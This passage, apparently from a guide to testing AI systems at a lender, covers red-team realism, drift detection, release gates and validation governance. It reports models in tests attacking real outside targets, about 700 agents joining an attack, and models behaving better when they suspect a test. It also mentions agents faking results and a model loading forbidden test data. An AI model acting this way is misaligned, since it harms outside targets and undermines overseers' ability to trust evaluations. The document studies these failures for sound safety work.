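Tighter limits can make a test less realistic. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Dan Lahav, who runs the testing firm Irregular, argues that tests need to match the real threat as closely as possible. Lahav and others suggest giving some models controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. This seems reasonable if someone is watching and can cut the connection, but evaluators also have to check that the controls work. Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some of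 its test environments accidentally had internet access, which models used to take offensive action against real targets.

### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Järviniemi and colleagues encountered this problem when they ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked at the reasons the models gave for not trying.

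| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
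| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from awareness of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives some evidence that awareness itself changes behaviour. It reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of a test, and less when they added it.

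Suspecting that a scenario is fake can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of samples, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought the targets weren't real. The attacks were outside its task whether or not it thought so.

The zero scores do not prove that either of those two models is safe. Even if all 100 scenarios were independent, the upper limit on each model's failure rate would be 3%, and it could be higher because a single automated process generated them all. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, so it might do worse where an attack is easier.

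### Developers, internal teams and outside evaluators

| Who tests | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' own team | Training data, unreleased versions and the model's internal workings | The company |
| A separate internal team | The same, if managers allow it | The company |
| A government institute | Whatever the company agrees to, sometimes without filters | Usually the institute |
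| METR and other outside groups | Whatever each agreement grants | Depends on the agreement |

Developers can test things that outsiders may never see. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had used its strongest models to search for weaknesses in its own containment, then strengthened it before resuming training. But a company can overlook its own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts, after which the company disclosed three cases of Claude models getting into real outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case only while gathering records for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

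A separate internal team has most of the developers' access and less reason to defend the developers' work. The AISI incident is some indirect evidence for this arrangement, because AISI's security team noticed the problem before the people running the evaluation did, although the security team was monitoring the network rather than red-teaming a model. An internal team at an AI company would still need the company's permission to publish.

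Government institutes can bring national security knowledge that private evaluators lack, as UK AISI pointed out in 2024. AISI also publishes unflattering results about named models. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. However, AISI's access has gaps. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning and run them without filters, but they knew too little about the training to say with confidence why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. AISI also described its 2025 work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could presumably have ended it.

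METR has worked with AI companies on widely varying terms. According to noze, METR's investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI and took no payment, which removes one pressure on an outside evaluator. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 had joined the attack. With Anthropic, METR agreed on an eight-week investigation that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Both sides must agree to any extension. URIBurner (2026) says the four companies covered in an earlier METR report saw a draft about a week before publication and could not veto it, although METR used material they had approved.

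The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants wider access so that outside experts can run the models involved and analyse their training data. Apollo Research (2026), another outside evaluator, argues that testers need to examine a model's internal workings because a model may notice that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Both organisations would gain from wider access, but AISI's difficulty in explaining the improvement in newer Claude models supports their case.

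The main objection to giving evaluators deep access is that each additional person could leak or lose something valuable. In a report supported by Google, RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, weighs levels of access against security risks and calls for shared definitions of those levels. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI. For the July incident, AISI and Anthropic instead limited the full transcripts to a few researchers at each organisation, while a larger group read versions without the sensitive details.

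## Drift tests: checking a model after release

Regression and red-team tests take place before a model is released. The model's results can get worse afterwards even if the lender doesn't modify it, because customers and the economy change and vendors alter the services it depends on. Validators check for this drift by repeating their measurements while the model is in use.

### Four kinds of drift

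Suppose the lender's dashboard shows that its assistant answered 83% of questions correctly in March and 77% in June. Customers may be asking harder questions, perhaps about a new type of mortgage. The questions may be the same, but the right answers may have changed because the lender raised its overdraft fee and nobody updated the documents. The vendor may have changed the language model. Or the assistant may be as good as before, but the AI model that marks its answers has become stricter.

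| What changed | Test that detects it | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Compare the current mix of borrowers or questions with the mix at validation | Any change in how well the model handles them |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | Compare forecasts with outcomes, or answers with current policy | Changes too recent to have affected any outcome |
| The model | Ask it the same questions again | New kinds of question, and expected answers that have gone out of date |
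| The scorer | Have it mark the same stored answers again | Any change in the assistant |

The last two tests are easy to confuse. One asks the assistant old questions again and scores its new answers, so a change in either the assistant or the scorer can affect the result. The other scores stored answers again, so only a change in the scorer can affect it.

Ordinary software monitoring catches none of these changes, because a model that gives worse answers still gives them promptly and without an error message. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) therefore recommends tracking measures such as answer length and similarity to earlier answers. It estimates that a silent change by a vendor takes between a day and several weeks to detect.

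### Changes in the inputs

Banks often measure a change in their borrowers with the population stability index. They sort borrowers into bins and compare the share in each bin now, $a_i$, with the share they expected, $e_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. Say the lender divided its borrowers at validation into four equal groups by forecast risk, and the shares have since moved towards the riskier groups.

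| Group | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | Logarithm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Riskiest | 25% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.105** |

The result is just over 0.1, the customary warning level. That level is a convention and is not adjusted for the number of borrowers or bins. With ten bins and 100 new borrowers, the index would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if the population had not changed. With four bins and 10,000 borrowers, chance alone would push the index above 0.001 only about 2% of the time, so a value of 0.05 would reflect a real shift but fall below the warning level.

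The index also doesn't show whether borrowers have become riskier or safer. If the four groups have default probabilities of 2%, 4%, 6% and 12%, this shift raises the average from 6% to 7.1%. The opposite shift, with 35% of borrowers in the safest group and 15% in the riskiest, lowers the average to 4.9% but gives the same index.

A scorecard can remain accurate after either shift. If borrowers in each group still default at the forecast rate, only the lender's mix of customers has changed. Conversely, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) warns that a debt-collection scorecard can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make borrowers less able to pay. Banks still use stability measures because they can calculate them immediately, whereas they can measure accuracy only after the outcome period ends.

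### Late and missing outcomes

The lender can count missed payments while it waits a year for defaults. If 3% of borrowers normally miss one in the first three months, it should expect about 60 among 2,000 new loans. If borrowers behave independently, the count should be between 45 and 75 in 95% of cases. A count of 90 would be a warning nine months before the full back-test. The lender should be less reassured by a count of 60 if it has meanwhile let struggling customers postpone their payments.

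The lender never observes some outcomes, such as whether rejected applicants would have repaid. To check whether the scorecard has become too strict, it could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and count the defaults, though it would have to accept some extra losses. A score of 540 implies a default probability of about 14%, so about 28 of 200 such borrowers should default. If only ten did, the scorecard would almost certainly be too strict for that group.

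For the assistant, staff can mark a random sample of answers each month, but this detects drift slowly. With 400 marked answers a month and a true accuracy of about 80%, the difference between two months has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so a three-point fall could easily be due to chance.

### The Basel back-test

Value at risk (VaR) is easier to monitor because a bank learns its gain or loss every day. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, set the consequences of poor results in advance. A bank counts its VaR breaches, which supervisors call exceptions, over 250 trading days. At 99% confidence, it should have about 2.5. The count places the bank in the green or yellow zone described earlier, or in a red zone, and affects its capital multiplier.

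| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier under the 1996 rules | Chance for a sound model | Chance for a model with twice the proper rate of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | Normally 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3% |

A sound model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model with twice the proper rate of exceptions stays in it 44% of the time. With only 250 days of data, no boundary could make both errors rare. The yellow zone is a reasonable response because it lets the supervisor hear the bank's explanation. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes the model is at fault because luck is such an unlikely explanation.

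Counting exceptions discards useful information, such as when they occurred. Four exceptions in one week leave a bank in the green zone, although a sound model would rarely produce four so close together. The FDIC therefore wants banks to look for clusters of exceptions and also check other percentiles of the loss distribution.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Vendors can change a language model without changing the name customers use for it. Concern about this grew in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. They reported that GPT-4 had become less accurate on prime numbers and that the share of its code that ran directly had fallen from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

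Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that the tests did not show this. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted that as a failure even if the code was correct. The number test contained only primes, so a model could score well by calling every number prime. The March version tended to do that, while the June version tended to call every number composite.

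A change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability, as the critics said, but it would still have broken a product that ran GPT-4's code automatically. The study is weaker evidence of secret changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says the fall in working code happened "without any version change", but the study openly compared two versions.

### Detecting a vendor's changes

Later researchers developed cheap ways to check whether a model behind a fixed name has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities that some vendors return with each word fragment. Their program sends the letter "x", requests one fragment in reply and records the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the program compares averages over many requests.

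Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a change after a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Asking 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year and detect the changes slightly less well.

They then monitored 189 endpoints (services that each offer one model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 a year per endpoint. Almost all involved open models, which users might have expected to be stable. No provider confirmed a change, and two declined to discuss details. The alarm threshold was strict, so most of the 37 are unlikely to be due to chance, but the cause could have been new hardware or software rather than a new model.

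In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) tested for changes using a model's replies, without needing its probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. They set the temperature to 0 and searched for short prompts to which a model sometimes gives one first word and sometimes another. The two words are almost tied, so a tiny change in the model can break the tie.

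The program keeps five such prompts and later sends each one three times. If a prompt has two equally likely replies, an unchanged model will give the same reply all three times in one case out of four. All five prompts would do this only about once in 1,000 checks. The program found persistent changes at eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. According to the provider's own records, one of these changes occurred because it had begun sending requests for an old Mistral model to a different, larger one. In a wider search, about a fifth of the endpoints had no suitable prompt, so the method did not work on them.

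Neither method shows whether a change matters. Both examine only the start of a reply, so they could miss a change that shortens answers, and they could raise an alarm over one that no customer would notice. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that compares longer generated text, but like the other two, it can't show why an application's behaviour changed. If any of these methods raises an alarm, the lender has reason to run its regression set on the assistant and compare the results with the old version's saved outputs.

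A contract for a fixed version reduces the problem but doesn't let the lender verify that it is getting that version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine model providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests. DeepSeek used one name, "deepseek-chat", for ten documented releases in 19 months. The hosting company Replicate does better by identifying each version with a code calculated from its contents.

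The lender should also read the terms of service before it starts monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restricted benchmarking. Five of the six relied only on general clauses about competing products, which probably wouldn't stop a lender from testing its own assistant.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) begins with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and a later change has to exceed that noise to count as drift. In Kaplan's tests, most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the AI scorer, so adding questions improved precision more than using a better scorer would.

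Kaplan then trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether they would seek unnecessary power, accept human control and refuse harmful requests. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. Its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but when reasoning was switched off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator might switch reasoning off to save money, long after the model passed its tests with reasoning on. The lender should therefore test its assistant at every reasoning setting it might use, although the result comes from one small model that Kaplan deliberately damaged.

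The choice of baseline also matters. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest asking a model the same thing many times and comparing the distribution of its answers with that of the previous period or with the original. They measure the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's shares in the two distributions. If the assistant passes a certain request to staff two percentage points more often each month, the monthly distance is only 0.02, which could pass as noise, but after a year the distance from the original is 0.24. The lender still needs the monthly comparison because it shows when a sudden change happened.

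### Anthropic's three bugs

A vendor can miss drift in its own service. In September 2025 Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained that some Claude users had received worse answers for several weeks because of faults in the systems that ran the models, although nobody had retrained the models themselves.

On 5 August, a bug at Anthropic began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change sent more traffic to those servers. In the worst hour, the share reached 16%. On 25 August, a configuration error on other servers made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third bug could make the system drop the most probable next word. A workaround had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the cause.

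Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases did not reveal the problem. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first bug was hard to detect. Even if every misdirected request had failed, a test score would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error on a 1,000-question test. A program that sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

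The harm was also uneven, which the average did not show. A user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it for later requests, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while most noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Users began reporting problems in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

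Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems customers use. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers. The lender can run similar checks by sending test questions from several accounts, through the same route as its customers' questions, and looking at the worst account's results as well as the average.

### Changes in the scorer

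An AI scorer is also a model that its vendor may change. The scorer in the earlier example reported 82.8% for an assistant with a true accuracy of 80%, because it passed 97.5% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones. Suppose that after an update it passes 93% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, so the dashboard shows

$$0.8 \times 93\% + 0.2 \times 15\% = 77.4\%.$$

The lender might spend weeks looking for a fault in an assistant that hasn't changed. If the new scorer re-marked 200 stored answers with the same mix of right and wrong, about 11 would go from pass to fail. If none went from fail to pass, chance would be unlikely to explain the changes.

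A newer version of a model can score work more leniently than the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient. The new Gemma model seemed stricter on a set of specially chosen proposals, but much less so on a broader sample. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but wrote a different explanation for each.

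These faults need different remedies. If all the scores have moved up or down together, the lender can adjust for the shift. If the order of the answers has changed, no adjustment can restore it, and the lender has to rescore the old answers or keep the old scorer. If nearly every answer gets the same score, the new scorer is useless for that task. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 scorer calls to distinguish these cases. The check has to use the kind of material the lender scores, because the Mistral model that failed on proposals could still tell good computer code from bad.

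Two runs of the same scorer normally disagree somewhat. When Zhang and Yang used each Mistral version to pick the best 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection changed between versions. Only 14 percentage points of that change exceeded what repeated runs of the same version produced.

A vendor may replace a scorer without telling anyone, so the lender needs to repeat the check regularly. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) adds fixed reference cases, which people have already marked, to the stream of new answers. If the gap between the scorer's marks and the human marks changes, the scorer has drifted.

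Li found that a common way of monitoring this gap is almost useless. It repeats a test at the 5% level every time a new result arrives, and each repeat is another chance for a false alarm. On one dataset, it raised false alarms in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the scorer has changed. The stake starts at 1, grows when the results support a change, and shrinks when they don't. If nothing has changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li ran ten such bets at once, one for each direction of change in each of five marking criteria, so the overall chance of a false alarm was at most 10%, however often the results were checked.

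With too few reference cases, a monitor can miss a change in the scorer or mistake it for a change in the assistant. With 200 cases and one re-marked after every five answers, the monitor detected a real change of scorer in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 new answers. With 50 cases, re-marked a quarter as often, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. In another test with the smaller set, a harsher scorer usually triggered the alarm for the assistant first, and the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs.

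The human marks can go out of date too. If the lender raises its overdraft fee, a stored answer that quotes the old fee becomes wrong, and a good scorer's mark will no longer match the old human mark. Staff should re-mark the affected cases and start a new baseline from that date.

### Who sets the alarm levels

The FDIC wants banks to decide in advance how large an error is acceptable, based on the normal spread of outcomes around a model's forecasts, and how they will respond to a larger one. Validators should set these error levels before release. They can estimate how often false alarms will occur by running the monitor on a period when nothing changed. If the lender watches 20 measures a month and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect an average of one a month, and staff may start to ignore them. With higher levels, the lender would get fewer false alarms but miss more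 real drift, so it should reserve the lowest levels for measures where a missed change would do the most harm.

People will want to change an alarm threshold when it is inconvenient, as JPMorgan did when it raised the CIO's VaR limit after the office had exceeded it. The team that owns the assistant could be free to make an alarm more sensitive, but making it less sensitive should require approval from a validator who gains nothing from keeping the assistant in use. The log should record the reason for the change, and the new threshold should apply only to later results, so that nobody can use it to close an open alarm. Whether an alarm leads to a repair, tighter limits or suspension should also be settled in advance.

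Abraham and Bucknall warn that vendors may tune their models to a fixed set of test questions while the models drift on everything else. The lender can tell a vendor the alarm level, but it should keep some of its monitoring questions from the vendor, as it does with the closed regression set.

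## How test results decide whether a model may be used

Regression, red-team and drift tests protect customers only if a bad result can stop the model. Organisations therefore use a release gate, which holds back a model until specified tests pass and a named person approves it. OpenAI already had tests that could block a release when it released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress, so a bad score on those would not by itself have stopped the update.

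### Who does what

The lender could divide the work on its customer assistant like this:

| | Regression test | Red-team test | Drift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A change to the model, instructions, documents or tools | First release, new permissions, a serious incident | A fixed schedule, a vendor's notice, a rise in complaints |
| Who runs it | Developers run the open set, validators the closed set | Testers who did not build the assistant | Operations staff, with validators checking the results |
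| Who holds the data | Developers hold the open cases, validators the closed ones | The red team | Validators |
| Who sets the threshold | Validators propose it and the risk committee approves it before the run | The same, including the severity scale | The same, before release |
| Who can stop the model | Validators can block the release | Validators can block the release, and testers can halt the test | Any duty manager can switch the assistant off, but only a validator can allow a restart |
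| What record remains | Versions, outputs and verdict | Full logs, including failed attempts, and time spent | Measurements, alarms and changes to alarm levels |

The assistant is deliberately easier to stop than to restart, because a duty manager's hesitation may let it reveal more balances, whereas a mistaken shutdown means a few hours of extra phone calls for the lender. The FDIC likewise wants the staff who control model risk to have the authority to restrict a model's use.

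### A new model from the vendor

Suppose the vendor announces a new language model and says it will withdraw the old one in 60 days. The head of customer service owns the assistant, so on day 2 she registers the change in the lender's inventory of models. The FDIC suggests recording the model's purpose, restrictions on its use, the people responsible, any exceptions to policy, and how long the model should remain valid.

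She and the validator then rate the assistant's materiality. In a framework for bank examiners, the OCC (2026) suggests basing such ratings on the consequences of a failure and on how much the system can do without a person, rather than on how technically advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter checks than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The assistant can't move money, but it tells thousands of customers their balances, so the two rate its materiality high. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may repeat this assessment after any material change.

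On day 4, before anyone has tested the new model, the validator writes down the thresholds and the severity scale, and the risk committee approves them:

- no new critical failures on the 1,000 closed regression cases;
- a weighted total for new failures no higher than the total for fixed ones, with weights of 1, 5 and 25 for minor, serious and critical errors;
- no repeatable way for the red team to see another customer's data;
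- no critical errors on 299 fresh customer questions.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, gives similar advice to makers of software that finds disease in medical images. It recommends that they finalize their performance measures and scoring process before an evaluation begins.

On day 8 the developers freeze the version they want to release. The freeze covers the vendor's model and its settings, and the lender's own instructions, documents, search software and tools. If the developers improve the instructions on day 10, that makes a new version and the run has to start again.

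The closed run takes four days and gives the same results as the earlier regression example. The new version fixes 45 failures and introduces 40, two of which reveal another customer's balance. The red team finds a wording that repeatedly triggers this fault. The 299 ordinary questions produce no critical errors, because customers seldom use that wording.

On day 13 the validator records two findings: the revealed balances (finding 1, critical) and ten wrong answers about fees (finding 2, serious). Each has a deadline and an owner on the development team. The developers can accept a finding, dispute it with evidence or ask for more time, but only a validator can close it, and only after a re-test. An AI agent could draft findings, but in the design Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes, it could never set a severity, approve a model or close a finding. If the agent's draft failed to save, the item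 would stay pending instead of counting as approved.

### A disagreement over severity

The developers accept finding 1 and agree to limit the assistant to the logged-in customer's account. They dispute finding 2, arguing that customers see the correct fee on a confirmation screen before they pay, so a wrong answer in the chat is only a minor error.

Without the two critical failures, the new failures have a weighted total of 78, compared with 65 for the fixes. The severity of the fee errors therefore decides whether the version can pass once the developers repair finding 1. The two sides can't agree, so on day 17 each sends a one-page argument to the chief risk officer, who gains nothing from the launch. Meanwhile, the old version stays in use, so the developers have no reason to prolong the dispute.

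The chief risk officer finds that six of the ten fees do have a confirmation screen. Re-rating those six errors would let the version pass. But the developers have asked to re-rate only the errors that count against them, and the five serious errors that the new version fixed also concerned fees. She has a second validator re-rate all 15 errors without knowing which version made each one. Four of the five fixed errors also involved fees with a confirmation screen.

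| Ratings of the fee errors | New failures | Fixed failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious | 28 + 50 = 78 | 40 + 25 = 65 | Fail |
| All new ones minor, as the developers asked | 28 + 10 = 38 | 65 | Pass |
| Six new ones minor | 28 + 6 + 20 = 54 | 65 | Pass |
| Both sides re-rated blind | 54 | 40 + 4 + 5 = 49 | Fail |

She can approve the version, approve it with limits or reject it. The FDIC says that a model with significant deficiencies should stay out of use, or run only under very tight constraints, until the bank resolves them. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model. She chooses approval with limits. Once finding 1 passes its re-test, the assistant may go live, but it must link to the list of fees instead of stating them. Without the fee questions, there are 28 new failures and 40 fixes, so the version passes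 for its remaining uses.

This dispute was easier to settle than the one over GPT-4o because both sides could point to specific errors. When the evidence is only a vaguer impression of a problem, the lender could let any experienced tester delay a release by two days, provided that someone uses the time to design a test for it.

### An urgent release

On day 20 the vendor discovers a security flaw in the old model and says it will shut that model down in two days. The re-test isn't due until day 30. The lender must either take the assistant offline and handle every question by phone, or use the new version before validation is complete.

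For the models its guidance covers, the Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may justify using one early. It expects the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The FDIC also wanted a timeline for finishing the validation. The chief risk officer follows both and grants an exception with four conditions:

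- The assistant loses all access to customer accounts, so it can't reveal a balance.
- It answers general questions from approved documents and passes everything else, including fee questions, to staff.
- Staff check 200 randomly chosen answers a day and can switch the assistant off.
- The assistant's credentials expire on day 36 unless a validator has approved it by then.

The expiry date guards against a condition that nobody follows up, as happened with JPMorgan's VaR model. If nobody acts, the lender loses the assistant, so the people who want it have to make sure the validation is finished. The lender should also count how often each team asks for an exception, because a team that reports an emergency every quarter is probably avoiding validation.

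By day 30 the developers have restricted the assistant's access to accounts and connected it to the current list of fees. The validators re-test it with replacement cases and newly worded attacks. There are now 27 new failures, none of them critical, and 66 fixes. The red team can't reach another customer's data. The chief risk officer approves full use on day 32. The assistant serves 5% of customers for the first week, with the alarm levels the committee approved earlier. The lender can't return to the old model, so it keeps enough staff available to take over if an alarm sounds.

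### Access and change controls

A written rule against looking at test data is weak protection. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote machine-learning code after receiving the exact location of the validation data. One prompt rewarded only a high validation score and told the model to load any test data it could find. Every working program written under this prompt opened the file when only prompts protected the data, but none succeeded when the operating system blocked access. This shows that permissions work even when instructions and incentives favour cheating. The experiment doesn't show how often a model would cheat unprompted, because programs written under ordinary instructions never tried to open the file.

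The lender can keep the closed cases, the scorer and the thresholds in a repository that developers can't read. Validators can read the assistant's code but not change it. The FDIC wants a log of every change to a model's code, and the lender should also bar people from approving their own changes. This rule should cover validators too, because a careless edit to a scorer can make every version pass. Administrators can often override such rules, so the system should report each override to internal audit.

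A log of access to the test data should show who used the data, under what conditions and with what result. The FDA wants the log to include tests whose results the company never reported. A validator with such a log could see if the developers had run ten tests and submitted only the best result.

A version hash ties a result to the version that produced it. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single character gives a different code. The lender can hash its own instructions, documents and software, but not a model on the vendor's servers. For that model, it records the version name and saves some of the model's answers to help detect a later change.

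In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) tested automated release gates against nine faults and manipulations. In one, a team signed its own passing result. In others, someone submitted a high-risk system as low-risk or reused a result from another deployment. A gate that checked only whether all the scheduled tests had passed stopped one of the nine. A gate that also required signatures, but didn't check whose they were, stopped three. The full gate stopped eight by checking who had signed, which versions and deployment the result covered, and whether it had expired. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla wrote the nine scenarios themselves, so these counts don't predict how many real manipulations each gate would stop.

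All three gates missed the case where a test depended on something nobody had listed. To see how often this happens, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes in 714 public projects that used a tool that reruns a step only if one of its listed inputs has changed. This avoided 83% of the work, but after 3.3% of changes the tool would have reused a result even though the underlying code or settings had changed. In 14 of 40 sampled cases, the change would plausibly have altered the output. Evaluation steps were the most exposed, with 4.9% of their reused results out of date.

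One project was the model that Cook County, Illinois, uses to value homes. In January 2024 someone corrected a line in the evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 instead of setting 1 as the minimum. The script was not on the list of inputs, so the tool would have kept the old evaluation results. The replay shows what the tool would have done, not whether anyone relied on those results. The maintainers added the scripts to the list that August, and the replay found no such errors in the next 141 changes.

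Across all the projects, automatically adding all the code a step imports reduced the reuse of outdated results from 3.3% of changes to 0.4%, with little extra work. The lender can do this for its daily tests and still rerun everything before a release.

### What to tell developers about a failure

Developers need details to repair a fault, but each detail they receive makes the closed test less useful. When companies reuse test data, the FDA recommends a strict separation in which only summary results leave the assessment team. It also recommends drawing cases at random from a larger, growing collection, retiring outdated ones, and limiting each case to a small number of uses. If the lender uses 1,000 closed cases for each of four releases a year and allows three uses per case, it needs about 1,330 new cases a year, or 26 a week.

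Companies that reuse test cases should report results for old and new cases separately. If an AI assistant gets 92% right on 600 reused cases and 87% on 400 new ones, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The developers may have fitted the assistant to the old cases, or the new cases may be harder. Testing a version built before any of the cases were in use can help distinguish these explanations, because harder cases should lower that version's score too.

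Developers need more than summary results for a critical fault. If the assistant reveals balances, the validator should give them the full conversation and log at once, even though she can't use that case as a test again. For a serious fault, she can write a new example with the same apparent cause. The new example may miss the real cause, so she should let the developers ask for the original if they can't reproduce the fault. For minor faults, she can give only the number of failures on each topic.

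*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) describes a test of AI agents with two sets of traps. A development set of 25 turns produces detailed scores, and a separate set of 10 turns decides only whether the agent passes. The allowed number of failures depends on how risky the agent's use is. Keeping the sets apart is sensible, but 10 turns are far too few for a release decision. Even if the turns were independent and the agent passed them all, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

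### Measuring whether challenge works

If validators' pay depends on the quality of their work, they have a reason to improve whatever figure managers use to measure it.

| Measure | How people can game it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings that changed a model | Report only faults that developers will gladly fix | Include findings that managers overruled, and sort by severity |
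| Number of findings | Split one fault into several or report harmless differences | Group findings by cause |
| Time taken to close a finding | Close it early or lower its severity | Re-test a sample of closed findings |
| Share of planted faults found | Learn the habits of whoever plants them | Change the planter and copy faults from real incidents |
| Serious faults found after release | Record faults as ordinary complaints | Read a sample of the complaints |

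Suppose one validator reports 20 findings and all of them lead to changes. A colleague reports the same 20, plus five serious ones that managers reject because fixing them would delay a launch. The colleague did better work, but only 80% of the colleague's findings led to changes, compared with 100% of the first validator's.

A measure of performance can also rise without any improvement in the work. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added one check to the fixed tests, the script that only repeats their results went from reporting three-fifths of the faults to four-fifths. Validators who only forward test results would likewise look better each time the lender bought better tests, so managers should separately count the faults that validators find themselves.

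To check severity ratings, two validators can rate the same findings without consulting each other. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

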